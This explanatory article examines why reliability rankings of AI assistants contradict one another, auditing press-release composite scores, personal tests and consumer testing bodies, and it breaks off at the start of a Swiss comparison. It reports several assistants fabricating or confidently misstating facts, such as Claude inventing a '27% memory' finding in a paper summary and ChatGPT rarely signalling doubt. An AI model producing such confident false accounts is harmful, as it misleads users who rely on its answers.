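# Why informal AI reliability rankings mislead and what rigorous comparison requires

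## What reliability rankings claim and why they disagree

AI assistants such as ChatGPT (OpenAI), Gemini (Google), Claude (Anthropic), Copilot (Microsoft), Grok (xAI), Meta AI and Perplexity answer questions in ordinary language. All of them sometimes give false answers, often in the same confident tone as true ones. A reliability ranking orders assistants by how well they avoid false answers. Many such rankings exist, and they contradict one another. For example, Perplexity had the second-worst result of ten assistants in one test in August 2025 and the best result of six in another test that September.

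The order of a ranking matters because many people act on what assistants tell them and few compare assistants themselves, so a published ranking may be the only comparison they see. The consumer organisation Which? had the research company Yonder survey 4,189 UK adults in September 2025. According to its report, *Consumer use and attitudes towards AI search tools*, 51% used AI tools to search the internet, and 47% of those users trusted the results to a reasonable or great extent. Among users, 19% often or always turned to an AI tool instead of a healthcare professional, 17% instead of a financial professional and 13% instead of a legal professional. Only 23% often or always checked one AI tool's results against another's. Among ChatGPT's users, 46% chose it because it was well known and only 28% because of the quality of its results.

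### Models, assistants and scores

Every assistant runs on a model, the trained system that produces the text, which usually has a version name such as GPT-5 or Grok 4. The company builds the assistant by adding web search, settings that the user can switch, and instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. Programmers can bypass the consumer app and send questions to a model through an API, which lets one computer program communicate with another.

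Scores can differ greatly between a bare model and an assistant that uses it with web search. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial chatbots with multiple-choice questions about the day's news. The chatbots got between 89% and 97% right with web search on, and between 51% and 61% with it off. A bare model's score may therefore be of very little use for judging the assistant.

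Company names are even vaguer, because one company can offer several AI products that differ in reliability. Google offers both the Gemini assistant and AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above ordinary search results. Laughlin's *Can you trust AI?* reports a test in which AI Overviews did better on legal and health questions and Gemini did better on money and consumer rights.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, and a leaderboard is a public table that ranks models or assistants by score. Scoring for factual questions usually starts by sorting replies into right answers, wrong answers, and abstentions, where the assistant says it does not know or declines to answer. Accuracy is the share of all questions answered correctly, and the error rate is the share of all questions answered incorrectly.

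Accuracy and error rate can produce opposite rankings. Suppose two assistants face the same 100 questions. A bold one answers everything and gets 60 right and 40 wrong. A cautious one declines 50 and gets 45 right and 5 wrong. The bold assistant has higher accuracy (60% against 45%) but also a higher error rate (40% against 5%). The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2025) reported a similar split in November 2025 on a set of difficult questions. Grok 4 came first for accuracy, while Claude models did best on the firm's measure of false answers. The firm's main index for these questions adds points for right answers, subtracts points for false ones and gives no penalty for refusals, so equal numbers of right and wrong answers produce a score of zero. On a scale like this, the cautious assistant in the example would score 40 and the bold one 20.

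Many rankings instead report a "hallucination rate", a figure for invented or false answers. The term has no settled definition. One author may count false answers as a share of all questions and another as a share of the questions the assistant did not answer correctly, so the two percentages are not directly comparable.

### Five kinds of ranking

Some rankings begin as press releases from companies in other lines of business. News Ghana's *ChatGPT Scores Worst for Workplace Reliability Study* reports one from Relum, which supplies casino games, and PhoneArena's *Which popular AI chatbots hallucinate the most?* reports one from Legal Guardian Digital, a search-marketing firm for law firms. Both companies combined a hallucination rate, customer ratings and service availability into a single weighted score.

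Reviewers also run personal tests. In October 2026 the presenter Mikah Sargent asked the research modes of four assistants one question about fitting a heat pump in a house in Sacramento, then checked the replies against official information on rebates and tax credits. TWiT's *ChatGPT vs. Gemini vs. Claude vs. Perplexity* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's ordinary web search, which Sargent ran as a control, got all the key facts right in two and a half minutes, while ChatGPT's slower "deep research" mode got the tax credit wrong. A test like this can expose a failure in useful detail, but one question is not enough to rank four products.

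Arena, a public website, ranks models on a leaderboard using visitors' votes. Arena's *How It Works* explains that a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models, and picks the better one before learning which models they were. The votes record preference, and someone who asked a question because they didn't know the answer may well prefer the false reply.

In an automated benchmark, software sends the questions and marks the replies. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Google DeepMind, gave 18 models 544 prompts that most people find easy. They ran each prompt six times per model and had another model grade the 58,752 replies. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ninth. A press office or podcast could not run a test this large by hand. However, the researchers tested the models without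 web search or the companies' own instructions, so the ranking may not hold for the assistants that people use.

Finally, some tests come from independent bodies that neither sell an assistant nor rely on the results to publicize another business. Which? had its own experts mark answers to consumer questions. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested how well AI search tools identify news articles and published the results in the *Columbia Journalism Review* as *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*.

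These categories overlap. Suzgun and colleagues are university researchers who ran an automated test. NewsGuard (2025) audits chatbots for false claims about the news, but it is also a company whose data is used to fine-tune AI models. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* describes an independent audit, but the graders were AI judges that Forum AI had calibrated against a panel of experts.

### Two assistants, eight results

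Perplexity and Grok show how far the rankings diverge.

| Assistant | Ranking | Date | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perplexity | NewsGuard, reported by Euronews (2025) | August 2025 | Second worst of 10: false claims in 47% of answers |
| Perplexity | Which?, general consumer questions | November 2025 | First of 6: overall score 71% |
| Perplexity | Legal Guardian Digital, reported by PhoneArena | May 2026 | First: composite score 85 out of 100 |
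| Perplexity | Which?, money questions | 2026 | Joint last of 5: overall score 60% |
| Grok | Tow Center, in CJR | March 2025 | 94% of queries answered wrongly |
| Grok | Relum, reported by News Ghana | December 2025 | Lowest hallucination rate of 10: false information 8% of the time |
| Grok | Suzgun and colleagues | February 2026 | Second of 6: accuracy 95.0% |
| Grok | Forum AI | May 2026 | Last of 4 for factual accuracy: at least one error in 43% of answers |

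A table like this can come about without anyone making a mistake, although a calculation error is possible. The 94% and the 95.0% for Grok are the most extreme pair, and they are quite easy to reconcile.

Tow Center researchers took excerpts from 200 news articles, ten from each of 20 publishers, and asked eight AI search tools to identify each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original among the first three results. Together the tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. Perplexity was wrong on 37%, and Grok 3, then in beta, on 94%. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles, signalled doubt in only 15 of its 200 replies and never declined to answer.

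This is a narrow task with strict marking. The researchers checked the article, the publisher and the web address, so a reply that named the right article but gave a wrong address could not count as fully correct. Of Grok 3's 200 citations, 154 led to error pages, so bad links probably account for a good part of the 94%. Bad links are a serious fault in a search tool, but the figure does not mean that 94% of Grok's answers to ordinary questions were false, which is how a reader who sees it in a list will probably take it.

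A year later, Suzgun and colleagues tested a newer version, Grok 4. For each question, Grok had to choose the one correct answer from five options, and it did not have to produce a working link to score the point.

Forum AI counted errors in a third way. Its 43% is the share of full written answers in which its judges found at least one factual error. Longer answers have more chances to include one. If an answer makes eleven separate claims, and each has a 95% chance of being right independently of the others, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.95¹¹, or about 43%. Real errors surely don't follow this pattern exactly, and Forum AI asked different questions from Suzgun and colleagues, but an assistant can get 95% of its claims right and still make an error in 43% of its answers.

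### The choices behind a placing

Anyone who makes a ranking has to decide when to test, which product and version to use, what to ask, how to word it, how many questions to ask, and how to grade the answers. The people behind these eight results made these choices differently.

A ranking's date matters because companies often change their products, so an old ranking can accurately describe a version that no longer exists. NewsGuard's auditors found no false claims in Perplexity's answers in August 2024, but a year later they found false claims in nearly half of them.

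Results also depend on the version and settings tested, even on the same day. The Tow Center tested free and paid versions of Perplexity and found that the paid one gave more correct answers but also had a higher error rate, because it declined to answer less often. When Which? tested the free versions of five assistants on personal finance in 2026, OpenAI objected that its own tests of ChatGPT with search enabled had produced different results.

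NewsGuard builds its prompts around false claims that are already circulating, whereas Which? asks about consumer matters such as tax codes, delayed flights and bad builders. An assistant that often searches the web could do well on the consumer questions and badly on the false claims, because its searches may return the pages that spread them. This might partly explain why Perplexity's two results from August and September 2025 look so different, though neither organisation tested the explanation.

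Wording can move scores as much as subject matter does. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary of the audit by Suzgun and colleagues, reports that Grok 4 kept 70% accuracy on questions that contained a subtle false premise, while GPT-5 fell to 19%. Scores also depend on how many times a model must answer correctly. In the benchmark by Kelly and colleagues, GPT-6.2 Astra led Claude Fable 5.2 by 4.4 percentage points on a single try and by 18.7 points when a model had to answer four related prompts correctly four times each.

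A reliability score depends on what the markers give credit for. Which?'s experts scored ethical responsibility as well as accuracy, so an assistant could lose marks for failing to suggest a professional adviser even if its facts were right. Markers must also decide how to score refusals. In NewsGuard's tests, the share of answers with false claims rose from 18% to 35% between August 2024 and August 2025, but the broader fail rate, which includes refusals, fell from 49% to 35% because the chatbots had stopped refusing to answer.

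The number of questions ranged from 15 in Which?'s money test to 3,136 in Forum AI's audit, with 2,100 in the audit by Suzgun and colleagues. Google complained that 15 queries were not a representative sample, and small samples make high scores as unreliable as low ones. The November 2025 results put Perplexity first with 71%, followed by AI Overviews with 70%, Gemini with 69% and Copilot with 68%. That test had 40 questions, of which AI Overviews answered only 28. If the 40 questions counted equally, the gap between Perplexity and Copilot was little more than the marks for one question.

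## How to check a company's study or a personal ranking

A composite score is one number made by weighting and adding several measures. Anyone can check such a score if the coverage gives the weights and the main figures. A good one to practise on is the December 2025 study by Relum, a casino games supplier, which named ChatGPT the least reliable of ten chatbots for work.

### Relum's risk scores

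Relum gave each chatbot a risk score from 0 to 99, where a higher score is worse. According to News Ghana, the score combined four measures: hallucination rate (here, how often the chatbot gave false information), customer ratings, response consistency, and downtime (the share of a two-month period when the service was unavailable). The hallucination rate counted for 50% of the score.

The figures below come from News Ghana, except for Grok's downtime, which comes from Teslarati's *Elon Musk’s Grok records lowest hallucination rate in AI reliability study*. Botpress sells chatbots to businesses, and DeepSeek and Kimi are Chinese AI assistants.

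| Assistant | Hallucination rate | Customer rating (of 5) | Downtime | Risk score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | 35% | 4.7 | 0.81% | 99 |
| Claude | 17% | 4.4 | 0.77% | 75 |
| Meta AI | 15% | 3.4 | rare | 70 |
| Botpress | 15% | 4.5 | 0.37% | 41 |
| Perplexity | 13% | 4.6 | 0.18% | 31 |
| Gemini | 38% | 4.4 | 0.05% | 13 |
| Copilot | 27% | not given | not given | 11 |
| Grok | 8% | 4.5 | 0.07% | 6 |
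| DeepSeek | 14% | 4.7 | none | 4 |
| Kimi | 13% | 4.5 | almost none | 3 |

Gemini had the highest hallucination rate of the ten, which supposedly decides half the score, yet it ranked fifth for reliability. News Ghana called this "an unusual case" and attributed it to Gemini's low downtime and good ratings.

The arithmetic contradicts that explanation. The risk score is ½H + ½O, where H is the hallucination part and O combines the other three measures, both on the 0 to 99 scale. The simplest choice for H is the hallucination percentage itself, so Gemini's 38% contributes 19 points. Even with perfect ratings, perfect consistency and no downtime, O can't fall below zero, so Gemini should score at least 19, but Relum gave it 13.

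People who build composite scores often scale each measure to the group instead, giving the worst performer 99 points and the best 0. Gemini had the worst hallucination rate, so its H would be 99. Half of that is 49.5, so its total score could not be as low as 13.

Claude's published score of 75 has the opposite problem, because it is higher than either scoring method allows. If Claude did as badly as possible on everything except hallucination, those other measures would add 49.5 points. With the raw percentage, its 17% hallucination rate adds 8.5, for a total of 58. With group scaling, Claude's rate is 9 points above Grok's 8%, on a range that runs 30 points from Grok to Gemini, so it adds 0.3 × 49.5, or about 15, for a total of about 64.

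These calculations assume that Relum added the parts together, that no part could be negative, and that nobody shifted or rescaled the totals afterwards. If Relum subtracted a constant from every total, for instance, the minimum of 19 no longer holds. The calculations also depend on the 50% weight, which News Ghana reports but Teslarati doesn't.

Comparing two assistants directly needs less guesswork about scaling. Perplexity's hallucination rate was 25 points lower than Gemini's and its customers rated it higher, yet its risk score was 31 against Gemini's 13. Only consistency and downtime could explain the gap. Their downtime differed by 0.13 percentage points, or about two hours in two months.

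Downtime seems to have driven the scores. Across the seven assistants with a published downtime figure, the correlation between downtime and risk score is 0.98, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. The correlation between hallucination rate and risk score for the same seven is 0.38. Meta AI is an exception, with few interruptions but a risk score of 70. It had the lowest customer rating and a low consistency mark, which may be why, but ChatGPT tied for the highest customer rating and still got the worst risk score.

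The cause is probably a wrong weight in the press release, a spreadsheet error, or a formula that the coverage doesn't describe. Whatever the cause, readers can't use the risk score to tell which chatbot makes things up least. ChatGPT's 0.81% downtime, about 12 hours in two months, is annoying, but it is a different fault from giving false answers.

Composite scores can also hide what matters, even when they are calculated correctly. DIGIT reports on a psyfi money study of AI assistants' investment advice, in which ChatGPT scored 82 out of 100 and Claude 72. Both scored 8.6 for accuracy, so the ten-point gap came from other measures, including the amount of jargon, relevance, and how far the quoted cryptocurrency prices were from the real ones. ChatGPT's prices were off by 3.09% on average and Claude's by 17.75%. Someone who wants cryptocurrency prices can use that measure and ignore the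 total.

### Where the percentages came from

The hallucination rates might still be sound, but the coverage gives readers little reason to think so. News Ghana describes testing "across multiple workplace scenarios" and checking the replies against verified sources. It refers readers to Relum's report for the full findings, and that report may say more. Neither News Ghana nor Teslarati gives the questions or says how many there were, which model versions Relum tested or who marked the replies. An 8% hallucination rate could mean 2 false replies out of 25 or 80 out of 1,000, and the larger test would deserve much more trust.

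A company can publish these details even when the study is partly marketing. The marketing site Neil Patel states that its accuracy test used 600 prompts in five categories, including control questions with known answers, on six named platforms, and that people graded the replies. Critics can check a method described in this detail, though the description doesn't make the results right.

The downtime figures also need care. IsDown's *LLM Providers Status Report* (2026) warns that each AI company reports incidents by its own rules, so a company with more incidents on record may just be more open about them. News Ghana doesn't explain how Relum measured downtime. If Relum used the companies' own status pages, it may have penalised companies for being more open.

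### The same figures five months later

In May 2026 Legal Guardian Digital published a similar study with a different winner. The agency directory Clutch lists the firm as having two to nine employees and offering "AI search optimization". One client wrote in a Clutch review that the firm manages the client's "backlink strategy". Backlinks are links from other websites, and they help a site rise in search results. A company can earn them by publishing a study that news sites cite and link to. Neither Legal Guardian Digital nor Relum sells an assistant, so neither has an obvious stake in which one wins, but both have an interest in a result that editors will want to print, such as a finding that the market leader is unreliable.

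Legal Guardian Digital used the same four kinds of measure as Relum, but reported uptime instead of downtime. Three news accounts together give most of its inputs: *Most Reliable Chatbots for Everyday Jobs* (Ebenezar, 2026), *Perplexity surpasses ChatGPT in reliability in daily work* (Cát Tiên), and a PhoneArena article. The table shows these inputs beside Relum's, with Relum's figure first in each cell and uptime converted to downtime. A dash means the coverage doesn't give both figures.

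| Assistant | Hallucination rate | Customer rating | Consistency | Downtime |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perplexity | 13% → 13% | 4.6 → 4.6 | 3.5 → 3.5 | 0.18% → 0% |
| Grok | 8% → 15% | 4.5 → 4.5 | 3.5 → 3.5 | 0.07% → 0% |
| DeepSeek | 14% → 14% | 4.7 → 4.7 | – | 0% → 0.48% |
| Kimi | 13% → 27% | – | 4.3 → 4.3 | – |
| Copilot | 27% → 27% | – | – | – |
| ChatGPT | 35% → 30% | 4.7 → 4.7 | 4.0 → 4.0 | 0.81% → 0.02% |
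| Gemini | 38% → 32% | – | – | 0.05% → 0.05% |
| Claude | – | – | – | 0.77% → 0.32% |
| Meta AI | – | 3.4 → 3.4 | 3.4 → 3.4 | – |

The two studies have identical figures in all ten pairs of customer ratings and consistency marks, and in three of the seven pairs of hallucination rates. Both also list Perplexity at $40 a month.

The matching customer ratings are the easiest to explain innocently. News Ghana says Relum took its ratings from review platforms. An average over many reviews changes slowly, so two companies that used the same platforms could easily get the same numbers. The matching consistency scores are harder to explain, because there is no standard way to score an assistant's consistency out of five. Two teams that each devised their own test would be very unlikely to agree to the decimal on five assistants.

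Identical hallucination rates are also a little surprising. If two teams independently asked an assistant 100 questions each, and its true rate was 13% both times, they would get the same percentage only about one time in twelve. Here the rates matched for three assistants, even though five months had passed and companies often update their models.

At least some of the inputs therefore probably came from a shared source. Legal Guardian Digital may have copied Relum, but both could have used the same third source, or the same agency could have prepared both studies. Somebody also changed four of the hallucination rates, either by testing again or by looking up newer figures. Kimi's rate rose from 13% to 27%, which might reflect a new version of Kimi. But 27% is also Copilot's figure, so it could be a copying error.

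Readers shouldn't count the two studies as independent tests. Both give Perplexity the same hallucination rate, customer rating and consistency mark, yet Relum ranked it sixth of ten and Legal Guardian Digital ranked it first of nine. Perplexity's downtime was 0.18 percentage points lower in Legal Guardian Digital's study. The rest of the change in rank must have come from other assistants' figures or a different formula.

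Outside tests don't match either study very well. In the NewsGuard audit that found false claims in 47% of Perplexity's answers, Claude did best at 10% and Gemini came next at 17%, Euronews reported. Relum's hallucination rates for Gemini and Perplexity were nearly the reverse, though Relum apparently asked about office work rather than the news. A chart on the data site Voronoi gives Grok 4 a "hallucination rate" of 64%, eight times Relum's figure for Grok, but the two figures may not measure the same thing.

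### How the coverage changed the results

News Ghana reported what Relum sells and listed all ten risk scores. Other sites gave less of this information and introduced errors.

Teslarati, which mostly covers Tesla and Elon Musk, led with Grok's 8% hallucination rate, which was indeed the lowest. The article then said that DeepSeek "followed closely" with a risk score of 4, although that is better than Grok's 6. RobotDyn's *Grok Outpaces ChatGPT in AI Bot Reliability Race* went further and said that DeepSeek ranked second. It also replaced "hallucination rate" with "false positives", which are wrong detections by a test, not invented answers. The two articles also quote Relum's chief product officer differently, with employees sharing "sensitive" company information in Teslarati's version and "confidential" information in RobotDyn's.

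Today Africa didn't mention that Relum is in the casino business. It wrote that Relum had "stress-tested" the chatbots and picked out Grok and DeepSeek as the most reliable, though Kimi had the best risk score. MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, then reposted the same text as *ChatGPT named least reliable work chatbot in new AI reliability report* (2025), with a disclaimer under the article that it doesn't guarantee the accuracy of what it reposts.

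The coverage of Legal Guardian Digital's study has similar faults. Ebenezar wrote that Grok falls short of Perplexity on consistency because Grok scored 3.5 out of 5, but he had given Perplexity the same score a few lines earlier. PhoneArena called Claude's 99.68% uptime the lowest in the study, but Cát Tiên reports 99.52% for DeepSeek. None of the three articles mentions that many of the figures had already appeared in Relum's study.

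These errors are small, and a reader could correct most of them from the articles' own numbers. The larger danger is that someone searching for the most reliable chatbot may find five articles that call ChatGPT unreliable and count them as five pieces of evidence, when all five are based on one press release.

### Personal tests

Reviewers who test assistants themselves usually show far more of their work. In TechRadar's *The ultimate AI search face-off*, Eric Hal Schwartz gave the same five prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Perplexity, soon after Claude gained web search. He asked for the latest NASA press release, the population of Auckland now and in 1950, next weekend's cultural events in Vancouver, a three-day weather forecast for Tokyo, and a summary of reviews of the latest Paddington film. He ranked Claude first, then Perplexity, ChatGPT and Gemini.

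Schwartz printed his prompts and his reasons, so a reader can see that his ranking is mostly about presentation. He liked Perplexity's numbered list for the NASA question and Gemini's graphic for the weather. He chose the weather partly because forecasts are easy to verify, but the article doesn't compare the replies with an official forecast. For Auckland's population, ChatGPT and Perplexity gave 1,711,130, while Claude and Gemini gave 1,711,000. He called the difference of 130 weird and didn't explain it, but Claude and Gemini had probably just rounded the figure.

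Gemini came last mainly because of one reply, in which it suggested ways to find events in Vancouver instead of listing any. Schwartz reports only one reply per prompt, so readers can't tell whether Gemini would have done the same on a second try.

A personal ranking might well change if the tester ran the same prompts again. Washington State University's *AI gets a D* describes an experiment in which Mesut Cicek and colleagues took more than 700 hypotheses from scientific papers and asked ChatGPT ten times whether research had upheld each one. In 2025 ChatGPT was right 80% of the time. But it was right all ten times for only 72.9% of the hypotheses, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists are rethinking how much we can trust ChatGPT*, and for several it answered "true" five times and "false" five times. A tester who asked one of those questions once would have recorded a pass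 or a failure more or less at random. If a test has only five prompts, chance alone can easily determine which model ranks first.

The tester also knows which assistant wrote which reply. For G2's *I Tested Perplexity vs. ChatGPT*, the writer gave both assistants the same prompts and tasks, after switching between them since late 2022. Years of use teach someone a lot about a product, but they also create expectations that are hard to set aside when marking a reply. The bias needn't favour the familiar product. Schwartz used ChatGPT more than the others but ranked it third.

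Hiding the assistants' names helps a bit, and a colleague can do this by pasting the replies into a document without labels. But Schwartz noticed that each assistant mostly kept to one style, with short replies from ChatGPT and essays from Claude, so a regular user might recognise them anyway. It works better to write down the correct answer before asking, then count factual errors separately from everything else.

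The main advantage of personal tests is that testers can ask about things they know thoroughly. In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Illingworth (2026) describes asking Claude to summarise his paper about poetry workshops and environmental change. Claude wrote that the paper had proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%. The study hadn't looked at memory, and the summary also got the year wrong. Illingworth caught this only because he had written the paper. The summary read well, and the precise figure made the claim look as if somebody had checked it.

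Unpublished questions from someone's own work are also less likely to be in a model's training data with their answers, and they fit what the person needs. An accountant who asks four assistants about ten of last year's client queries, and already knows the answers, will learn how well each assistant handles those queries, which no general ranking can show. Asking each question three times, in a new chat each time, would make the result considerably more reliable. The result would still apply only to those queries and that accountant, so publishing it as a list of the most reliable assistants would claim too much.

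### Checks that take ten minutes

1. Look up who made the ranking and what they sell. A commercial maker is no reason to throw a study out, but it is a reason to want the details.
2. Follow the links back to the original report. Count all the articles that lead to the same report as one source.
3. Look for the questions, how many there were, the model versions, the dates of the test and who marked the replies. If the report gives none of these, don't rely on its percentages.
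4. Find out what the main percentage is a share of: all questions, all answers, or only some of them.
5. If there is a composite score where higher means worse, take the assistant with the worst figure on the most heavily weighted measure and multiply that figure by the weight. Its total shouldn't be lower than the result, unless the maker explains how they rescaled it.
6. Sort the assistants by each measure in turn and see which order the final ranking most resembles. That measure probably matters most, whatever the stated weights are.
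7. Search for two or three of the exact figures together with an assistant's name. An older study with the same numbers may turn up.
8. Find a test of the same assistants by someone else, from about the same months. If the order is very different, compare the questions before deciding which to believe.
9. For a personal test, count the prompts and the replies to each, then see whether the winner would still win without its best one.

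## Who runs the test: how consumer testing bodies work

Consumer testing bodies have more to lose from a wrong ranking than a casino supplier that ranks chatbots, because people pay them for fair comparisons. The best known are Which? in the UK, Consumer Reports in the US and Stiftung Warentest in Germany. For decades they have compared products such as washing machines and cars, often against the wishes of makers whose products did badly. Which? and Stiftung Warentest have now also tested AI assistants.

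### Safeguards for ordinary products

Consumer testing bodies get much of their money from readers. The German parliament set up Stiftung Warentest in 1964 to give consumers impartial information. It sells two magazines, with paid circulations of 285,000 and 185,000, has more than 140,000 paying subscribers online, and publishes its results without adverts. Consumer Reports is a non-profit with paying members, and Which? also sells memberships. A magazine that carries no adverts can report that a kettle is dangerous without losing an advertiser.

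Companies do pay these bodies for one thing, the right to show a good rating in their advertising. Which? has an Endorsement Scheme, and Stiftung Warentest licenses its logo. *Jahresbericht 2018*, Stiftung Warentest's annual report, has a chapter on the licence system. The tester earns this money only when some products do well, which gives it a mild reason to be generous overall, though not to favour any particular company.

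Stiftung Warentest's staff buy products anonymously in shops, so the maker can't supply a specially prepared sample. The German motoring club ADAC normally does the same. When it can't, it picks a sample at random from a larger stock. For services, Stiftung Warentest sends trained testers who pose as ordinary customers.

Before buying anything, the staff write an investigation programme. Independent laboratories then run the tests to the foundation's specifications. Writing the programme first makes it harder for testers to change the criteria once they know which product is winning, and lets outsiders criticise a specific plan before testing begins.

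Some of those outsiders come from industry. Stiftung Warentest's Advisory Council, which can suggest topics and veto planned projects, has six consumer representatives, six industry representatives and six independent experts. The foundation also has specialist advisory boards, and the Federation of German Industries (BDI) publishes a handbook for the industry experts on these boards, *Leitfaden für die Sachverständigen der Industrie bei der Stiftung Warentest* (2016). In a separate tip sheet, BDI advises these experts to check that the test criteria and their weights match practical experience, and to suggest wording for the published results. The foundation can overrule a majority of an advisory board, but it has to record its reasons in writing.

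Stiftung Warentest also sends makers advance notice before publication, normally with the measurements but not the ratings, so a company can report an error without bargaining over its grade. Companies take the process seriously because the ratings affect sales. According to BDI's *Spielraum der Industrie bei Waren- und Dienstleistungstests der Stiftung Warentest*, three in four Germans regularly consult Stiftung Warentest, consumer advice centres or similar organisations before buying something.

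### Guide 46 and the German courts

The two main international standards organisations jointly publish ISO/IEC Guide 46, which sets out general principles for comparative tests of consumer products and related services. It covers the choice of products and samples, the test methods, the ratings and the published report. In outline, the samples should be what consumers really get, the tests should be repeatable and relevant to normal use, and readers should be able to see how the testers reached their verdict. The guide is voluntary, so a company can ignore it and still publish a ranking.

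German law requires published product tests to be neutral, expert and objective. The Federal Court of Justice set this standard in 1975, when it ruled on a Stiftung Warentest comparison of ski bindings. A test counts as objective if the testers made an honest effort to get the right result, even if the result later proves wrong. The court gave testers wide discretion, provided that their methods and conclusions are defensible.

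A standard like this has to balance the maker's rights against the tester's. The headnotes to a 2023 Munich judgment, LG München I's *Voraussetzungen eines zulässigen vergleichenden Warentests*, describe a critical product test as both an interference with the maker's protected business and an exercise of free expression. If testers were liable for every mistake, few would dare to publish a bad rating.

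Testers can still make serious mistakes. In 2020 Stiftung Warentest rated a Pyrexx smoke detector "poor". It withdrew the rating years later because unsuitable test conditions had put the product at a disadvantage, according to Euro Security's *When tests become a matter of market power* (2026). By then Pyrexx had lost sales, and taz reported in April 2026 that the Higher Regional Court of Frankfurt had held the foundation liable. MTR Legal's *Frankfurt Higher Regional Court* explains that the case depended on the reliability of the test procedure, not on whether anyone may call a product inadequate.

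AI tests could draw similar complaints. A tester could switch off an assistant's web search, ask it about this week's savings rates and rate it "poor". Even if the tester marked the answers correctly, the conditions would be wrong for a product that most people use with search on.

### Which?'s test of 40 questions

Which? ran its first large comparison of assistants in September 2025. It put 40 questions to six tools: ChatGPT, Gemini, Google's AI Overviews, Copilot, Meta AI and Perplexity. The questions covered money, law, health and diet, and consumer rights and travel.

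Which? ran each test from a UK internet address, using a clean browser on a virtual machine, a simulated computer running inside a real one. The researchers could reset the virtual machine to the same starting point after every run, so that nothing left over from one question would affect the next. They also kept the text of each reply and a video of each search.

Each of the four subject areas included a question with a deliberate mistake or garbled wording. In the money section, the researchers asked how to invest a £25,000 annual allowance for an ISA, a tax-free savings account. The actual allowance was £20,000. Laughlin reports that ChatGPT and Copilot missed the error and gave advice that could have led someone to break the tax rules. Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity corrected it, and two of them suggested what to do with the other £5,000. Planted errors are a good test because users often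 get facts wrong in their questions.

Experts at Which?, including staff from its money and legal helplines, marked the replies for accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility, which includes giving suitable warnings. The top four scored between 71% (Perplexity) and 68% (Copilot), too close to rank reliably on 40 questions. ChatGPT scored 64% and Meta AI 55%.

These percentages are average marks, so 71% does not mean that Perplexity answered 71% of the questions correctly. An answer with one wrong detail might still earn most of the marks.

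AI Overviews came second with 70%, but its score covers only the 28 questions for which Google showed an overview. Which? disclosed this and wrote that it had "proportionally adjusted" the score to keep it comparable. But the adjustment can only correct for the number of questions, and how AI Overviews would have done on the other 12 is unknown.

The published scores are compatible with either Perplexity or AI Overviews doing better on the 28 questions that both answered. If the other 12 questions were hard and Perplexity averaged 61% on them, it must have averaged about 75% on the 28 to reach 71% overall, which would put it five points ahead of AI Overviews. If the 12 were easy and Perplexity averaged 81% on them, its average on the 28 would be about 67%, and AI Overviews would be ahead.

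Google probably leaves out overviews selectively, and may well do so when a topic is sensitive or the search results conflict. If so, AI Overviews skipped some of the harder questions. Scoring each missing overview as zero would cut the score from 70% to 49% and move AI Overviews from second place to last, behind Meta AI. Zero seems harsh, though, because someone who gets no overview still gets ordinary search results and hasn't been told anything false.

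The simplest fix is to compare all six tools on the same 28 questions and report separately how often each tool answered. Which? had the data to do this. Laughlin compared AI Overviews with Gemini on the questions both answered, but the main table compared the tools on different sets of questions.

### Fifteen money questions

For its 2026 test of personal finance, Which? dropped Meta AI and asked the other five tools 15 questions chosen from popular online searches. In *Can AI replace financial advice?*, Rowe interviewed Josh Wilson, the Which? data journalist who ran the test. Wilson reinstalled the browser each time. Specialists marked the answers in their own fields, such as pensions.

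The experts gave up to 20 marks for each of five criteria. Which? adapted these from HELM, a Stanford University framework for evaluating language models. The criteria changed slightly from 2025, with honesty added and relevance and usefulness combined.

The test also allowed some conversation. When an assistant asked for personal details before saying how much someone could borrow for a mortgage, the researchers always gave the same ones: a job, a salary of £35,000 and £10,000 saved for a deposit. This is closer to normal use than a single question and answer, and the fixed details kept the comparison fair.

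Which? published the marks for each criterion. The last column below is an extra calculation, a plain average of the first four criteria.

| Assistant | Accuracy | Honesty | Relevance and usefulness | Clarity and context | Ethical responsibility | Overall | Without ethical responsibility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini | 67% | 69% | 67% | 70% | 69% | 68% | 68.3% |
| Copilot | 66% | 69% | 66% | 71% | 60% | 66% | 68.0% |
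| AI Overviews | 61% | 69% | 64% | 63% | 60% | 63% | 64.3% |
| ChatGPT | 58% | 65% | 58% | 66% | 54% | 60% | 61.8% |
| Perplexity | 58% | 69% | 56% | 68% | 47% | 60% | 62.8% |

Unlike Relum's risk scores, these totals add up. In every row the average of the five criteria rounds to the published overall score.

The choice of criteria also affects the results in the table. Without ethical responsibility, Gemini's lead over Copilot shrinks so much that it could be due to rounding, and Perplexity moves ahead of ChatGPT. Giving marks for warnings is reasonable, because a person who gets a wrong answer is less likely to lose money if it comes with a clear suggestion to see an adviser. But the accuracy column is a better guide for readers who want to know which assistant gets its facts right.

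Perplexity fell from first in 2025 to joint last in 2026. This doesn't show that Perplexity got worse, because the second test had only money questions, slightly different criteria and newer versions of the products. Gemini beat AI Overviews on money questions in both tests.

Some of the errors came from the assistants' assumptions about where the user lived. Wilson named the UK in many of the questions but deliberately left it out of one about travel insurance for existing medical conditions. ChatGPT and Gemini replied that insurers look back 60 to 180 days, which is American practice. UK insurers usually ask about at least the past two to five years. A tester in the US could have marked the same reply as correct.

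### Tests in Switzerland and Germany

In December 2025 the Swiss broadcaster SRF reported a larger comparison on its consumer programme *Kassensturz*. The University of Applied Sciences and Arts Northwestern Switzerland (FHNW) had given ten chatbots 331 everyday, professional and creative tasks. It graded the chatbots on the Swiss school scale, where 6 is the best and 1 the worst.

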